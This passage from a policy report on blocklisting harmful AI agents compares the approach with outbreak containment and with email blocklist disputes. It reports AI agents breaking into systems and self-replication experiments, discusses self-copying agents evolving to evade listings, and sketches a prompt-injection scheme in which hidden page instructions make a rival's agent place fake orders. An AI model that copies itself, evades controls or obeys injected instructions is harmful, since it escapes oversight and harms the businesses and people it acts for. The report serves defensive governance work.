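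In the cases above, the AI companies were running their own agents and eventually disclosed the incidents. This makes an operator's halt button look more useful than it would be in general, since criminals do not disclose their own attacks. The Agent Incident Registry has 110 records of attacks or attempted attacks in real use. A person running a downloadable model on rented or stolen machines would have no reason to obey a request to stop. The cloud provider could still end the rental, but it would first have to know which customer to investigate.

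## Disease outbreaks and digital containment compared

Health authorities have tried to contain outbreaks across borders for much longer than anyone has tried to block harmful AI agents, and in recent years they have begun to measure how long each stage of containment takes. Their measurements are relevant to an international blocklist, which would also require many separate organisations to cooperate.

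### Notifying WHO within 24 hours

Nearly every country has accepted the International Health Regulations, a binding set of rules for health threats that could cross borders. Article 6 requires a government to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event that might become an international emergency. Governments must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox and a new type of human influenza. For anything else, officials answer four questions in an annex: whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO.

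The 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO starts when officials finish assessing the event, which may be long after the first patient fell ill. Suppose a woman develops an unfamiliar fever on 1 March and a doctor reports it on 9 March. The report reaches the capital on 10 March, officials finish their assessment on 12 March, and they notify WHO on 13 March. The government has met the deadline, but the disease has had twelve days to spread.

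A similar 24-hour reporting duty for AI companies would have the same gap, because it would start only when a company noticed an incident. One of the incidents in Anthropic's test runs went unnoticed for about seven months, and the duty would not have shortened that time. It would have helped more in the Medicare case, if OpenAI knew about the breach well before it told the Australian government.

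Officials also disagree about which events to report. Each country has a National Focal Point, an office that communicates with WHO and with other governments. Talwar and Kirk (2026), in *Description of events reported to the Australian National Focal Point, 2014–2023*, cite a 2011 experiment in which focal points judged invented outbreaks and did not always agree with each other, or with a panel of experts, about which ones required notification. Talwar and Kirk counted 967 reports to Australia's focal point in ten years, but its records did not reliably show when each event began, when somebody detected it or when the response started, so nobody can use them to work out how quickly Australia detected events or responded to them. AI incident databases have the same weakness when they record the date of the announcement instead of the date of the harm.

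Under Article 9, WHO can collect information from news reports and other sources without waiting for governments to come forward, and it then verifies that information, according to *The WHO Disease Outbreak News during the Covid-19 pandemic*. The operator of an agent blocklist would probably need the same freedom, because the company running an agent often has the best evidence and a reason to withhold it.

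### The 7-1-7 target

In 2021, a group of public health specialists proposed the 7-1-7 target for outbreaks. Health workers should detect every suspected outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the responsible public health authority within 1 day of detection, and complete the early response within 7 days of notification. If all three deadlines are met, the early response is complete within 15 days of the outbreak's emergence.

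For a disease that is new to an area, emergence is the day the first known patient developed symptoms. For one that is always present, it is the day cases rose a set amount above their usual level. Detection is the day anyone first records the event in any system. The early response has seven parts, including sending investigators, confirming the cause in a laboratory, treating patients safely and informing the public, and it is complete only when staff have finished all the parts that apply.

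Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, applied the definitions to 41 events from 2018 to 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The median times were 6 days for detection, less than a day for notification and 8 days for the early response. Only 11 events (27%) met all three targets. The slowest detection took 157 days.

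Speed varied greatly by disease. Six of the eleven outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever, met all three targets. None of the ten outbreaks of measles, polio and yellow fever did, and the median response to those took 31 days. The countries chose which events to include and needed records good enough to reconstruct the dates, so their performance in this sample may be better or worse than usual.

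Liberia has since made the target part of its routine reporting. In *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*, Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues (2026) examined 134 events between January 2024 and June 2025, most of them mpox outbreaks. Staff took a median of 6 days to detect an event, less than a day to notify and 7 days to respond. They met the detection target in about 71% of events, the notification target in 98%, the response target in 59% and all three in 43%.

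Liberia's rules also use two thresholds. One suspected case of mpox or Lassa fever is enough to raise an alert, but a full response requires laboratory confirmation. GitHub similarly separates quick warnings from checked removals.

Thailand has the largest set of results. Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, studied 1,435 events over the same 18 months as the Liberian study. They had all the necessary dates for 827 events, of which 410 (50%) met all three targets. The median time was less than a day for detection and for notification, and 2 days for the response. However, two thirds of the events were single cases, which staff may record and deal with faster than clusters. The events with missing dates could also have been slower.

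Thai law sets much tighter limits for 13 dangerous diseases, including Ebola and plague. Officials should report them within three hours and investigate within twelve. For a slightly wider group that also includes emerging diseases, the median response took one day, but the median detection took five. The most common obstacle Thai officials recorded was patients' delay in seeking care, which a strict reporting law can't shorten. Some of the late reports concerned 19 suspected cases of the respiratory disease MERS, all of which tested negative. Health authorities tolerate such false alarms partly because a report alone does not restrict anyone.

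*Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* (Moussana, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) examined 83 outbreaks that African countries reported for 2024. It found medians of 4 days to detect, less than a day to notify and 1 day to begin a response. Its definitions differ from the 7-1-7 ones, including by timing the start of the response and not its completion, which explains part of the difference from the 7 or 8 days above.

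### The stages side by side

The table compares these medians with the delays measured for blocklists and the dates of two agent incidents. The outbreak totals are sums of the medians, so they only roughly estimate how long a typical outbreak takes from start to finish.

| Case | Detect | Notify | Respond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-1-7 target | 7 days | 1 day | 7 days | 15 days |
| Outbreaks in five countries, 2018–22 | 6 days | Under a day | 8 days | About 14 days |
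| Outbreaks in Liberia, 2024–25 | 6 days | Under a day | 7 days | About 13 days |
| Outbreaks in Thailand, 2024–25 | Under a day | Under a day | 2 days | 2 to 4 days |
| Outbreaks in Africa, 2024 | 4 days | Under a day | 1 day, to the start only | About 5 days |
| Addresses that scan the internet | 1 to 3 days until most lists add them | Part of the same delay | Depends on each user of the list | At least 1 to 3 days |
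| Phishing pages | 9 hours | Part of the next delay | 7 hours until browser warnings peak | 16 hours |
| Poisoned LiteLLM release | No separate figure | No separate figure | No separate figure | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 4 to 7 days | 4 to 7 days | 9 days | 20 days |
| Earliest of the first three Claude incidents found | About 3 months | 3 days | Test already over | About 3 months |

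In the table, OpenAI is the responsible authority for the Hugging Face incident because only OpenAI could stop its agents. Hugging Face detected the break-in between four and seven days after the first reconstructed action. The two companies connected their investigations on the eleventh day, and OpenAI shut down the last known copy of the models nine days later. By the outbreak targets, the incident would have met the one for detection and missed the other two.

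Notification is the part of outbreak response that public health does well. The median notification time is under a day in every study, because the person who recognises a suspected case usually knows whom to call. Hugging Face, by contrast, did not know whom to call about the AI agents that attacked it.

Detection is slower and harder to fix in both fields. Bochner and colleagues found that 61% of the obstacles to detection arose in clinics and communities, and the most common was that health workers did not suspect the disease. The organisations that Anthropic reached after its agents' break-ins had not suspected anything either.

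### Delays counted in doublings

A two-hour delay does little harm when an outbreak doubles every month, but is far too long when it doubles every minute. Dividing the delay by the doubling time gives the number of times infections double before the response takes effect. The WHO Ebola Response Team estimated in 2014 that Ebola cases in Liberia were doubling every 23.6 days. CAIDA measured a doubling time of 37 minutes for the Code Red worm, and the Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds at first.

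| Delay | Set against | Doublings during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia's 13 days | Ebola | 0.55 |
| LiteLLM removal, 1 hour 44 minutes | Code Red | 2.8 |
| Phishing blocklists, 16 hours | Code Red | 26 |
| Gateway that downloads its list every 5 minutes | Slammer | 35 |
| LiteLLM removal, 1 hour 44 minutes | Slammer | Over 700 |

Response times alone can mislead because threats spread at different speeds. PyPI removed the LiteLLM release about 180 times faster than Liberia's health system completes its response to a typical outbreak, which takes 13 days. But Code Red infections would have doubled nearly three times before PyPI's removal, while Ebola cases would have grown by less than half in 13 days. These pairings are hypothetical, since LiteLLM was not a worm and Liberia's recent outbreaks were mostly mpox. A blocklist would have to act within about 20 minutes to do as well against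 Code Red as Liberia's system would against Ebola, and within five seconds against Slammer.

The larger numbers in the table are impossible in practice, because a worm runs out of machines to infect. Code Red needed fewer than 19 doublings to spread from one machine to all 360,000, so a blocklist that took 16 hours to arrive would have come after the worm had infected them all.

The comparison makes medicine look better than it should, for two reasons. A removed package stops spreading from that registry immediately, but completing the seven response actions doesn't stop a disease, and cases may keep rising for months. Ebola also spreads slowly. Early estimates of the doubling time of COVID-19 in Wuhan ranged from about three days to a week, so 13 days would allow roughly two to four doublings. Late detection can allow far more spread. Watakulsin and colleagues point out that doctors in West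 Africa misdiagnosed Ebola for months after the 2013 outbreak began, and more than 11,000 people died. If cases double every 23.6 days, a three-month delay allows a 14-fold increase.

Self-copying agents might spread at speeds closer to those of diseases than those of worms. At the 39-hour doubling time from the experiment by Guan and colleagues, a list as fast as the phishing blocklists would allow only 0.4 doublings, fewer than Liberia's system allows Ebola.

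### Where the comparison fails

One version listing covers every copy of tallyfetch 2.4.1, but doctors have to find and test infected people one at a time. In the African outbreaks, the median time from sample collection to laboratory result was three days, and for polio it was 47 days. No treatment reaches every copy of a virus at once, so version listing has no real equivalent in medicine, but instance listing closely resembles isolating patients.

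A hospital that isolates a patient has to feed, treat and protect that person, often for weeks, whereas the owner of an AI agent can stop it, delete it and start a clean copy in minutes. This makes a quick response much easier, though a clean copy can still load harmful instructions from a saved memory.

Quarantine restricts people who have rights. The International Health Regulations require governments to respect people's dignity, human rights and fundamental freedoms when they apply the rules, and an official who confines someone must be able to justify it. Programs have no such rights under current law, so a blocklist operator can list an agent on weaker evidence than a court would need to detain a person. But the agent's owner and customers do have rights, and a mistaken listing harms them.

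Medicine has an advantage because a virus cannot deliberately evade detection. It changes through random copying errors, most of which do not help it, and it cannot find out what test a laboratory is using. Someone who runs a harmful agent can read the public list and change the file to avoid a match. A doctor can also isolate a feverish patient without knowing which strain is responsible, and the patient cannot return the next day as a different person, whereas an agent can return with a new key and address.

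### Could AI systems evolve?

So far, people have made most of the changes that let harmful code get past a blocklist. Some scientists think AI systems could soon begin to change without anyone directing them. In *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels use "evolvable AI" for systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. Such systems copy themselves, pass on their features with some variation, and produce variants that differ in how well they survive and multiply.

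They distinguish two ways this could happen. In a breeder scenario, people decide which systems get copied, much as farmers choose which animals to breed. In an ecosystem scenario, systems copy themselves in an open environment, and the ones that spread best become most common, whatever people want. The second is more dangerous, but they doubt the first would remain safe, because breeding AI for intelligence might make it better at escaping, whereas breeding cattle for milk and meat did not have that effect.

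Müller and colleagues' most relevant argument for blocklists is that any imperfect control favours whatever escapes it, just as widespread use of antibiotics has produced resistant bacteria. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that AI could evolve much faster than living things because it can pass on what it has learned and improve its own design instead of relying on chance mutations. Müller and colleagues recommend that people keep complete, centralised control over whether AI systems can reproduce.

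The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, thinks they overstate how close the danger is. He accepts that blind natural selection among AI systems would be dangerous, but argues that today's AI is domesticated because companies and customers mostly choose obedient systems. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental program that rewrites itself, keeps the better versions as judged by coding tests that people selected. Chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control.

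Much of the disagreement is about AI models that anyone can download and alter. Müller and colleagues think the thousands of users who copy and change such models for their own purposes already look like an ecosystem, because nobody is in charge of the whole. Boudry compares these users to the many medieval farmers who bred crops and dogs without a central plan. Some of these users may be criminals, but he would still blame the result on their intentions. He adds that breeders with different aims are less likely to produce one selfish type.

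If some AI systems began to reproduce in the wild, Boudry agrees that eradicating them would be very hard. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a true catastrophe. The Slammer worm only partly supports his view, because defenders recovered from it but could not react before it had spread worldwide.

Boudry published a shorter version of the objection in PNAS, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in July in *Reply to Boudry*. They invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious or irreversible harm. They also argue that people can judge complex AI systems only by testing their behaviour, and that tests can miss rare but disastrous failures. As evidence that the threat is near, they cite experiments in which AI systems copied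 themselves, including the one by Air and colleagues.

That experiment is weaker support than the reply suggests. Müller and colleagues call the copying "unauthorized", but Air and colleagues had told their agents to do it. The experiment also does not show that copies have begun to compete and change in the way evolution requires.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that the precautionary principle counts the risks of a new technology but not the harm of doing without it. His examples include the countries that suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine over blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. On judging systems by their behaviour, he notes that farmers did the same for thousands of years before anyone understood genetics. He nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree more about urgency than about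 policy.

### What this means for version listings

If Müller and colleagues are right, blocklisting versions of a self-copying agent could help its altered copies. Suppose such an agent has 1,000 copies, ten of which have rewritten part of their own code. If a blocklist operator lists the common version and every enforcement point complies, 990 copies stop. The other ten no longer have to compete with them for vulnerable machines. If the ten doubled every 39 hours, there would be 1,000 copies again in about eleven days, none matching the listed hash.

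Doctors face the same problem with tuberculosis and treat it with several drugs at once, since a bacterium that resists one drug is unlikely to resist them all. An operator could similarly combine the version listing with cancelling credentials, closing accounts and limiting how many machines a program may contact, so that a copy would have to get past all of these at once. This argument against relying on version listings alone applies only if the copies can change themselves and pass the changes on.

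On Boudry's view, a list operator is dealing with people. The criminals who altered ARTEX after its developer withdrew it were breeding it in his sense, and whoever released the later waves of the npm worm probably was too. The police can trace and arrest such people, and an operator can publish new entries as antivirus companies do. His view is more reassuring about human survival than about blocklists, because a person can get round a listing at once, while evolution has to wait for a useful variant to appear. Breeders with many different aims would also produce many variants, and each would need its own entry.

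Behaviour can also change while the model version stays the same. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran groups of 20 agents through 25 rounds of difficult arithmetic. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before each task. They earned money for each answer, but in one market they paid a fine for wrong answers, and in the other they paid for every piece of text they produced. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents with new ones, whose prompts were reworded copies of a successful agent's. The agents never learned the rules or their results.

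Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market with fines. In the market that charged for text, it fell to 10% because the surviving prompts told agents to answer without showing any working. One began "You are a silent calculator". Agents that wrote less were cheaper to run but made more mistakes, so accuracy fell even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers. In a third group, where the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy rose to 67%, so the rewording itself may explain part of the improvement in the market with fines, but it cannot explain the fall in the market that charged for text.

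The experiment was small and artificial, with one model, one kind of task and no agent trying to do harm. It still shows that a version listing could miss differences between agents, because the 30 runs produced 1,751 different prompts on a single unchanged model. Blocklisting Claude Sonnet 4.6 would stop the accurate agents along with the unreliable ones, and blocklisting prompts by their hashes would require a new entry for almost every replacement.

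Ancestry would be a better basis for a listing in this case. In eight of the ten runs of the market that charged for text, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder. With a record of which prompt came from which, one entry for the founder and its descendants would have covered the whole group. Rana and Singh (2026) propose this kind of record in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter responding to Müller and colleagues. They would require developers of high-impact agents to keep the history of each agent's prompts, memory, tools and model changes, and to sign every variant so that it can be revoked.

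They also propose checking whether an agent system can evolve. The check would cover whether the system can create new instances, whether its changes persist in the copies, whether it can alter itself, whether some variants gain an advantage over others, and what access it has to the outside world. A system that violates certain limits, such as a ban on renting cloud computers without a person's approval, would not be released. An operator could use the same check to decide which agents a version listing can cover reliably and which need a listing by ancestry.

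Lineage records depend on honest developers. An attacker who alters a downloadable model has no reason to record its ancestry, and an agent that rewrites itself on a hijacked computer would not carry the records with it. Enforcement points could refuse every variant that lacks a valid signature, which would turn the blocklist into a list of approved agents. That would stop unknown variants before anyone identified them, but it would also shut out hobbyists and small companies whose agents had done nothing wrong.

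## Disputes over wrong listings and list operators

The owner of a wrongly listed agent needs a correction and compensation for lost business. Email and web-search lists have led to disputes over both for more than twenty years, and their operators have failed in several ways.

### The e360 lawsuit

The best-known case involved Spamhaus, then a British non-profit organisation, which publishes lists of spam sources. It listed e360 Insight, an Illinois company that sent advertising emails for other businesses. In 2006 e360 sued for defamation and for interference with its contracts and future business. Spamhaus objected that an American court had no authority over it, but then withdrew its answer and stopped defending the case. The judge ruled for e360 by default and awarded $11,715,000 on the word of its owner, David Linhardt. According to a later ruling by the same court, published by Justia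 as *e360 Insight, LLC et al v. Spamhaus Project, The*, $9.25 million of this was for work e360 said it might have won from prospective customers.

In 2007 an appeals court upheld the default judgment against Spamhaus but cancelled the damages and the court order. Linhardt's statement alone could not prove the loss with "reasonable certainty", according to FindLaw's *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (2007). Judge Hamilton (2011), in *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*, writes that Linhardt then repeatedly failed to appear for questioning, after which e360 raised its claim to $135 million and named 16 new witnesses. The trial judge excluded the witnesses and awarded $27,002, which the appeals court cut to $3 because e360 had calculated its lost revenue instead of its lost profits. Richard Posner, another judge on the appeal, called the damages case "grotesque", according to ABA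 Journal's *7th Circuit Judge Blisters Lawyer for 'Grotesque' Damages Argument*.

Owners of AI agents would face the same difficulty in proving a loss. Suppose a company's agents would have brought in $100,000 in a week and cost $85,000 to run. If a wrong listing stops them for that week, the company loses $15,000 in profit, and it needs good records to prove that loss.

The $3 award does not mean that operators can safely list anyone. The judgment against Spamhaus stood, and because Spamhaus defaulted, no court in the case decided whether the listing was correct. The listing may well have been justified. Spamhaus (2011) writes that e360 also sued the internet provider Comcast and lost, and that the judge in that case called e360 a spammer. This account comes from e360's opponent, but e360's conduct in its own lawsuit hurt its credibility.

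An operator abroad can also come under pressure through companies it depends on. While Spamhaus was refusing to pay, e360 asked the court to make ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, remove Spamhaus's domain. The judge refused, partly because this would have stopped all of Spamhaus's lawful work. Another court might agree to such a request, and an agent list that lost its domain could become unavailable in every country at once.

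List operators are more legally exposed in their home courts. In New Zealand, two internet companies sued Alan Brown, who ran an early mail blocklist called ORBS. The list closed in 2001, and Brown had to state that he had listed the companies inappropriately and sell his own internet business to cover the costs.

### Listing a whole provider

Some operators deliberately list innocent customers to put pressure on the company that hosts them. SORBS, a blocklist founded in Australia in 2001, called these "escalated listings" and justified them by saying that some providers don't care about spam. Customers who can't send email will complain or leave, which gives the provider a reason to remove its spammers.

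Spamhaus used a similar tactic in 2007 against nic.at, Austria's domain registry. The registry had refused to suspend domains that Spamhaus said criminals were using for phishing, because it believed Austrian law required proof of false registration first. Spamhaus listed the registry's mail server for several days. The domains eventually went offline, but the listing had punished the registry for following Austrian law as it understood it. This problem would often arise with an international agent list, because a cloud company in one country may have no legal right to close an account that a list operator in another country wants closed.

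In March 2013 Spamhaus added address blocks belonging to CyberBunker, a Dutch hosting company, to its blocklist. MajorGeeks' *Large-scale DNS DDoS attack on Spamhaus* reports that almost 80% of spam filters used the list, and that CyberBunker's customers were suddenly almost unable to send email.

Opponents of the list retaliated by flooding Spamhaus with traffic. Cyber Defense Magazine (2013) reports that its website and mail server went down on 16 March and recovered on 18 March, the day Spamhaus hired Cloudflare. The attack was sending about 10 gigabits a second when Cloudflare took over, according to Prince's *The DDoS that almost broke the Internet* (2013). It grew to more than 140 gigabits by 22 March, according to Cisco's *Chronology of a DDoS* (2013), and later to more than 300. Krebs on Security (2016) reports that it briefly knocked Cloudflare offline. The attackers also took down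 the website of the Composite Blocking List, which supplied Spamhaus with data.

Sven Olaf Kamphuis, who ran a company that provided services to CyberBunker, denied involvement. In November 2016 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence and sentenced him to 240 days, 185 of them suspended, according to DutchNews' *Dutch hacker found guilty of 2013 cyber attack but won’t be jailed* (2016). He had already spent the other 55 in custody. The court said he had put the proper functioning of the internet at risk, SecurityWeek reports.

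The conviction came more than three and a half years after the attack, so the threat of prosecution would not protect an agent list while it was under attack, and its operator would need to pay for strong defences from the start. Cisco also mentions a false routing announcement during the attack. Such an announcement can divert traffic meant for one network to another, which could let an attacker answer a list's queries in the operator's place unless enforcement points checked a signature on every entry.

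### Lists that nobody maintains

The Abusive Hosts Blocking List (AHBL) was a volunteer project that had listed spam sources since 2003. Its administrator, Brielle Bruns, announced on 26 March 2014 that she would close its public lists, according to *Status of dnsbl.ahbl.org*. Vamsoft's *DNSBL AHBL shuts down* (2014) reports that they were empty by 29 March. But thousands of servers kept sending queries, and the machines that answered them cost money to run. On 26 December Bruns gave a last warning, which *Reminder* (2014) reprints, and from 1 January 2015 AHBL answered every query as if the address were listed.

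She hoped that administrators would notice their mail failing and remove AHBL from their settings. Word to the Wise's *AHBL Wildcards the Internet* (2015) explains why this often didn't work. Many servers used AHBL as only one part of a spam score, so its answer raised the scores of messages without blocking them all. Many small servers also ran unattended for years.

An administrator's neglect could therefore harm people who had done nothing wrong. In January 2015, a user trying to register on the forums of the Debian software project was told that his address was blacklisted, possibly because he was a well-known spammer. He told a Debian (2015) mailing list that the link for more details led to a lookup tool that no longer existed. In June, Forrest B. (2015) reported in *dnsbl.lua returns false positive for all checks to dnsbl.ahbl.org* that the network scanner Nmap still consulted AHBL.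 Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, removed AHBL from one package's settings in January 2018, three years after the list started giving false answers.

A closed list's network addresses can also pass to an unrelated owner. Goldsmith (2009), in *Check your email servers*, describes how this happened with blackholes.us. Tired of the unwanted queries, the new company set up a server that answered every query as if the address were listed.

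SORBS closed in the opposite way. Proofpoint, the security company that had owned it since 2011, switched it off on 5 June 2024, citing the "sustainability of the service", according to Heise's *Blocked out*. SmarterTools' *sorbs is gone* (2024) reproduces a notice from the founder, Michelle Sullivan, who lost her job in the closure. She wrote that the lists would be emptied and the domain parked on special servers. HetrixTools (2024), which monitors blocklists, then mistakenly told some customers that SORBS had removed their addresses. Mail administrators feared that spammers, who had wanted the domain for years, would acquire it. Whoever controlled it could have listed a competitor's mail servers at every site that still sent queries.

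A single Proofpoint employee had maintained SORBS, which had about 12 million entries and 200,000 users at its peak, Techzine reports. An agent list could come to depend just as heavily on one person or one company's budget. Before launch, its operator should probably set aside enough money to keep the domain for several years after closure, and require users' software to drop the list automatically when its signature expires. Software that also queried a test entry that should never be listed would have caught AHBL's false answers on the first day.

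### One wrong character at Google

On 31 January 2009, Google labelled almost every search result in the world with "This site may harm your computer", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google mistakenly warns that search results ‘may harm your computer’* (2009). A Google employee had added a slash to the company's list of harmful sites, and the system applied the entry to every web address because they all contain a slash.

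Google first said that it got the list from StopBadware, a non-profit group. StopBadware's leader denied this, and Google then admitted that its own staff had made the mistake, according to iTnews' *Google glitch puts surfers in a quandary*. In its corrected statement, quoted by Data Center Knowledge, Google said that it keeps the list itself and that StopBadware helps with the criteria and removal requests. If Google itself was briefly confused about whose list it was, the owner of a blocked website had little chance of knowing whom to contact.

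The Next Web's *Google Broke Because of Human Error!?* (2009) reprints Google's timings. The warnings began appearing between 6:27 and 6:40 a.m. California time and disappeared between 7:10 and 7:25. Google was already releasing its updates in stages, but the whole release took only 13 minutes, and the correction started 43 minutes after the first error. If Google had spread the update evenly over four hours, only about 18% of users would have received it when the correction began.

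A four-hour release would be far too slow for a list that has to stop stolen passwords within minutes. But an operator could release entries at different speeds depending on how much they block. An entry for one file could go out everywhere at once, while one that would stop more than, say, 1,000 agents could go to a few enforcement points first. The operator's software could also refuse to publish any entry that matched a set of well-known harmless agents. A similar check would have caught Google's slash entry.

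The error shows that warnings alone can do damage. Google had not removed any sites from its results, but a user quoted by Battelle (2009) considered its search useless until the company fixed the problem. Battelle also repeats an unconfirmed report that Gmail was marking ordinary messages as spam, which would mean that one bad entry had affected a second product.

### Is a listing an opinion?

Operators commonly defend themselves by saying that a listing is an opinion and that each network decides whether to act on it. Techdirt's *e360's $11 Million Win Against Spamhaus... Now Reduced To Just $3* (2011) argued that e360's case was silly because a listing is an opinion. The appeals court came close to the second defense when it wrote that Spamhaus "did not actually block any email" and merely provided a list. But Hamilton wrote this to explain why Spamhaus's staff would not know how many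 messages other companies had blocked, not to decide whether Spamhaus was responsible for the blocking.

The argument that a listing is an opinion works mainly against defamation claims, which concern false statements. The trial judge had awarded e360 only $1 for defamation but $27,000 for interference with its contracts. A company could sue for interference over an agent listing that contained no false statement, though it might have to show that the operator had acted improperly.

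Some listings, such as "this agent is untrustworthy", express a judgement, while others, such as "version 2.4.1 sends passwords to an outside address", make a claim that is either true or false. An operator who gives precise reasons is therefore easier to sue than one who gives none. This would give operators an incentive to be vague, even though the owner of a wrongly listed agent needs precise reasons to challenge the listing.

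The argument that using a blocklist is voluntary was reasonable when thousands of mail administrators each picked their own lists. It was weaker by 2013, when most email providers and many governments and universities used Spamhaus's data, according to The Next Web (2013). CDRinfo's *Spamhaus Reports Huge Cyberattack* reports that Cloudflare, which was defending Spamhaus against the attack, estimated that Spamhaus's lists were directly or indirectly responsible for filtering up to 80% of daily spam. Senders whose messages were blocked could not ignore Spamhaus, even though administrators still could.

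Choice would mean even less if a few cloud companies, model hosts and package registries applied the same agent list by default. A company that rents machines from one of them would not have chosen the list and might not know about it until its agents stopped. The list operator could say the cloud company made the decision, and the cloud company could say it relied on the operator. The opinion defence would be more convincing if each platform had to decide which categories of entry to enforce, tell its customers, and let them override an entry for their own agents where nobody else was at risk. That last condition would rule out overrides in most serious cases, including tallyfetch 2.4.1.

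### False reports and the evidence for a listing

None of these disputes appears to have begun with a false report from a competitor, but agents make such reports easier to stage. An online shop could hide instructions on one of its pages that cause a rival's price-comparison agent to place hundreds of fake orders. The shop could then report the agent and supply genuine logs of the orders. If two other shops colluded with the first and did the same, the list operator would have three truthful accounts of the orders and no sign of what caused them.

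To find the cause, the list operator needs to know what the agent read. Pustozerova and her colleagues warn that manipulated input may exist only briefly, and they recommend keeping a full, tamper-proof record of everything an agent receives. But that record belongs to the agent's owner, who may be the attacker or may not want to share it. The researchers also point out that someone who knows the reporting rules can design an attack that leaves no trace in the logs.

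An operator has no court's power to demand documents. It can refuse reports that lack evidence, and it can tell an owner who appeals that the entry will stay until the logs arrive. A fair rule would ask for more evidence as the listing becomes broader:

- For a day's listing of one network address, a signed log of the attack from an identified victim could be enough.
- For a package version, the operator should have the file and should be able to reproduce the theft by running it.
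- For a model version, one bad agent proves very little. The operator should have to show that the harm follows the model across different owners and tasks, and that the host cannot stop it by closing accounts.

Spam traps give mail operators particularly convincing evidence. Nobody has ever asked for mail at these addresses, so, as Word to the Wise notes, there is no argument about whether the recipient wanted the message. Decoy systems for agents would provide weaker evidence, since an agent may visit one while doing harmless research. An attempt to steal the decoy's passwords would be much better evidence than a visit.

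Operators also have to decide how much evidence to show. Spamhaus (2024) emails a provider's abuse team about a listing and lets it see the full details. Word to the Wise reports that the blocklist SpamCop stopped giving some bulk-email companies data about specific blocks, and that the filtering company Cloudmark cut back its support for senders. Word to the Wise blames companies that repeatedly asked for the same data without fixing the problem. An agent list would probably have to limit repeat requests too, but the first request should always get a full answer.

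Punishing people for mistaken reports would discourage honest ones. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest a model for AI incidents from European aviation, where staff must report certain safety events but are protected from punishment. That protection would be hard to combine with a blocklist, because a company that reports its own agent's mistake and finds the agent listed in thirty countries an hour later may not report the next one. A list operator could promise not to list an agent that its owner has reported and already stopped, since a listing would then achieve little.

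### Who may order a listing

A government could also ask an operator to list an agent because it dislikes what the agent does. China's planned identity system would give an official body this kind of power over every agent a person has registered. He et al., who include the system's designers, call this power a "pseudonymous kill switch" and admit that several questions remain open. They do not say which agencies may ask to blocklist an owner, how the owner could appeal or obtain compensation, or whether anyone will publish how often this happens.

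They suggest an independent supervisor with real power, regular reviews, rules that expire unless renewed, and published totals. They first proposed these controls for the power to identify an agent's owner, but they argue that the power to cut off agents needs them too.

Appeals would be especially important for victims of identity theft, because the researchers expect some criminals to register agents under stolen identities. If the State Information Center blocks a stolen identity, it may also stop the victim's own agents, such as one that orders medicine or pays bills. The victim would need a way to prove the theft without using any of the blocked services.

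An international operator could publish a short list of who may request an entry and apply the same evidence rules to everyone on it, including governments. It could also publish a log of official requests, with a delay for those tied to police investigations. A government could still order platforms in its own country to block an agent, but these measures would prevent that order from spreading abroad as if it were a technical finding.

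### Paying for a wrongly listed model

Suppose a list operator mistakenly lists a hosted model version that 5,000 companies use, and the host switches it off. If each company loses $1,000 in profit an hour and the correction takes 12 hours, the total loss is $60 million.

The companies would probably bear most of it themselves. They have no contract with the operator, which may be a small non-profit organisation (Spamhaus had 38 employees in 2013) that could not pay $60 million even if it lost in court. Their contracts with the host may limit what the host owes for an interruption. Their own customers may also have claims against them for late work.

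*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that companies can price and insure such losses if they agree in advance who will bear them. A blocklist operator could accept liability up to a fixed sum when it breaks its own rules, for example by listing a model without the required evidence. Platforms that use the list could pay for insurance to cover that liability. A host could accept liability for losses that occur after the operator withdraws an entry, which would give the host a reason to update quickly. Companies could reduce their losses by keeping a second model ready, although it may behave differently and need testing first.

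This arrangement would leave out people who have no contract with anyone involved, such as a patient whose hospital's booking agent stops working. It would also make the list more expensive to join, and a company that can't afford the insurance might ignore the list.

### Contracts that a listed agent has made

A listing stops an agent at the enforcement points that use the list, but it does not withdraw the authority its owner gave it. If a list operator in Germany lists a Brazilian company's purchasing agent, a supplier that doesn't use the list can still accept the agent's orders, and the company will normally have to pay for them.

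Withdrawing an agent's authority may not help until the supplier hears of it. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites *Drew v Nunn*, an 1879 English case, for this common-law rule. A man had presented somebody to a trader as his agent and later became insane, which legally ended the agent's authority. He was still bound to the trader, who had not known of his insanity.

Such gaps could be expensive with software. Suppose the Brazilian company withdraws its agent's authority at 10:00 on learning that someone has hijacked it, and the agent orders $20,000 of goods at 15:00 from a supplier whose gateway updates at midnight. The company may have to pay. If the agent's credential had lasted only one hour, the supplier's software would have rejected it from 11:00 at the latest. But the company would have to renew one-hour credentials 24 times a day for each agent, and a fault in the renewal system would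 stop all its agents within an hour.

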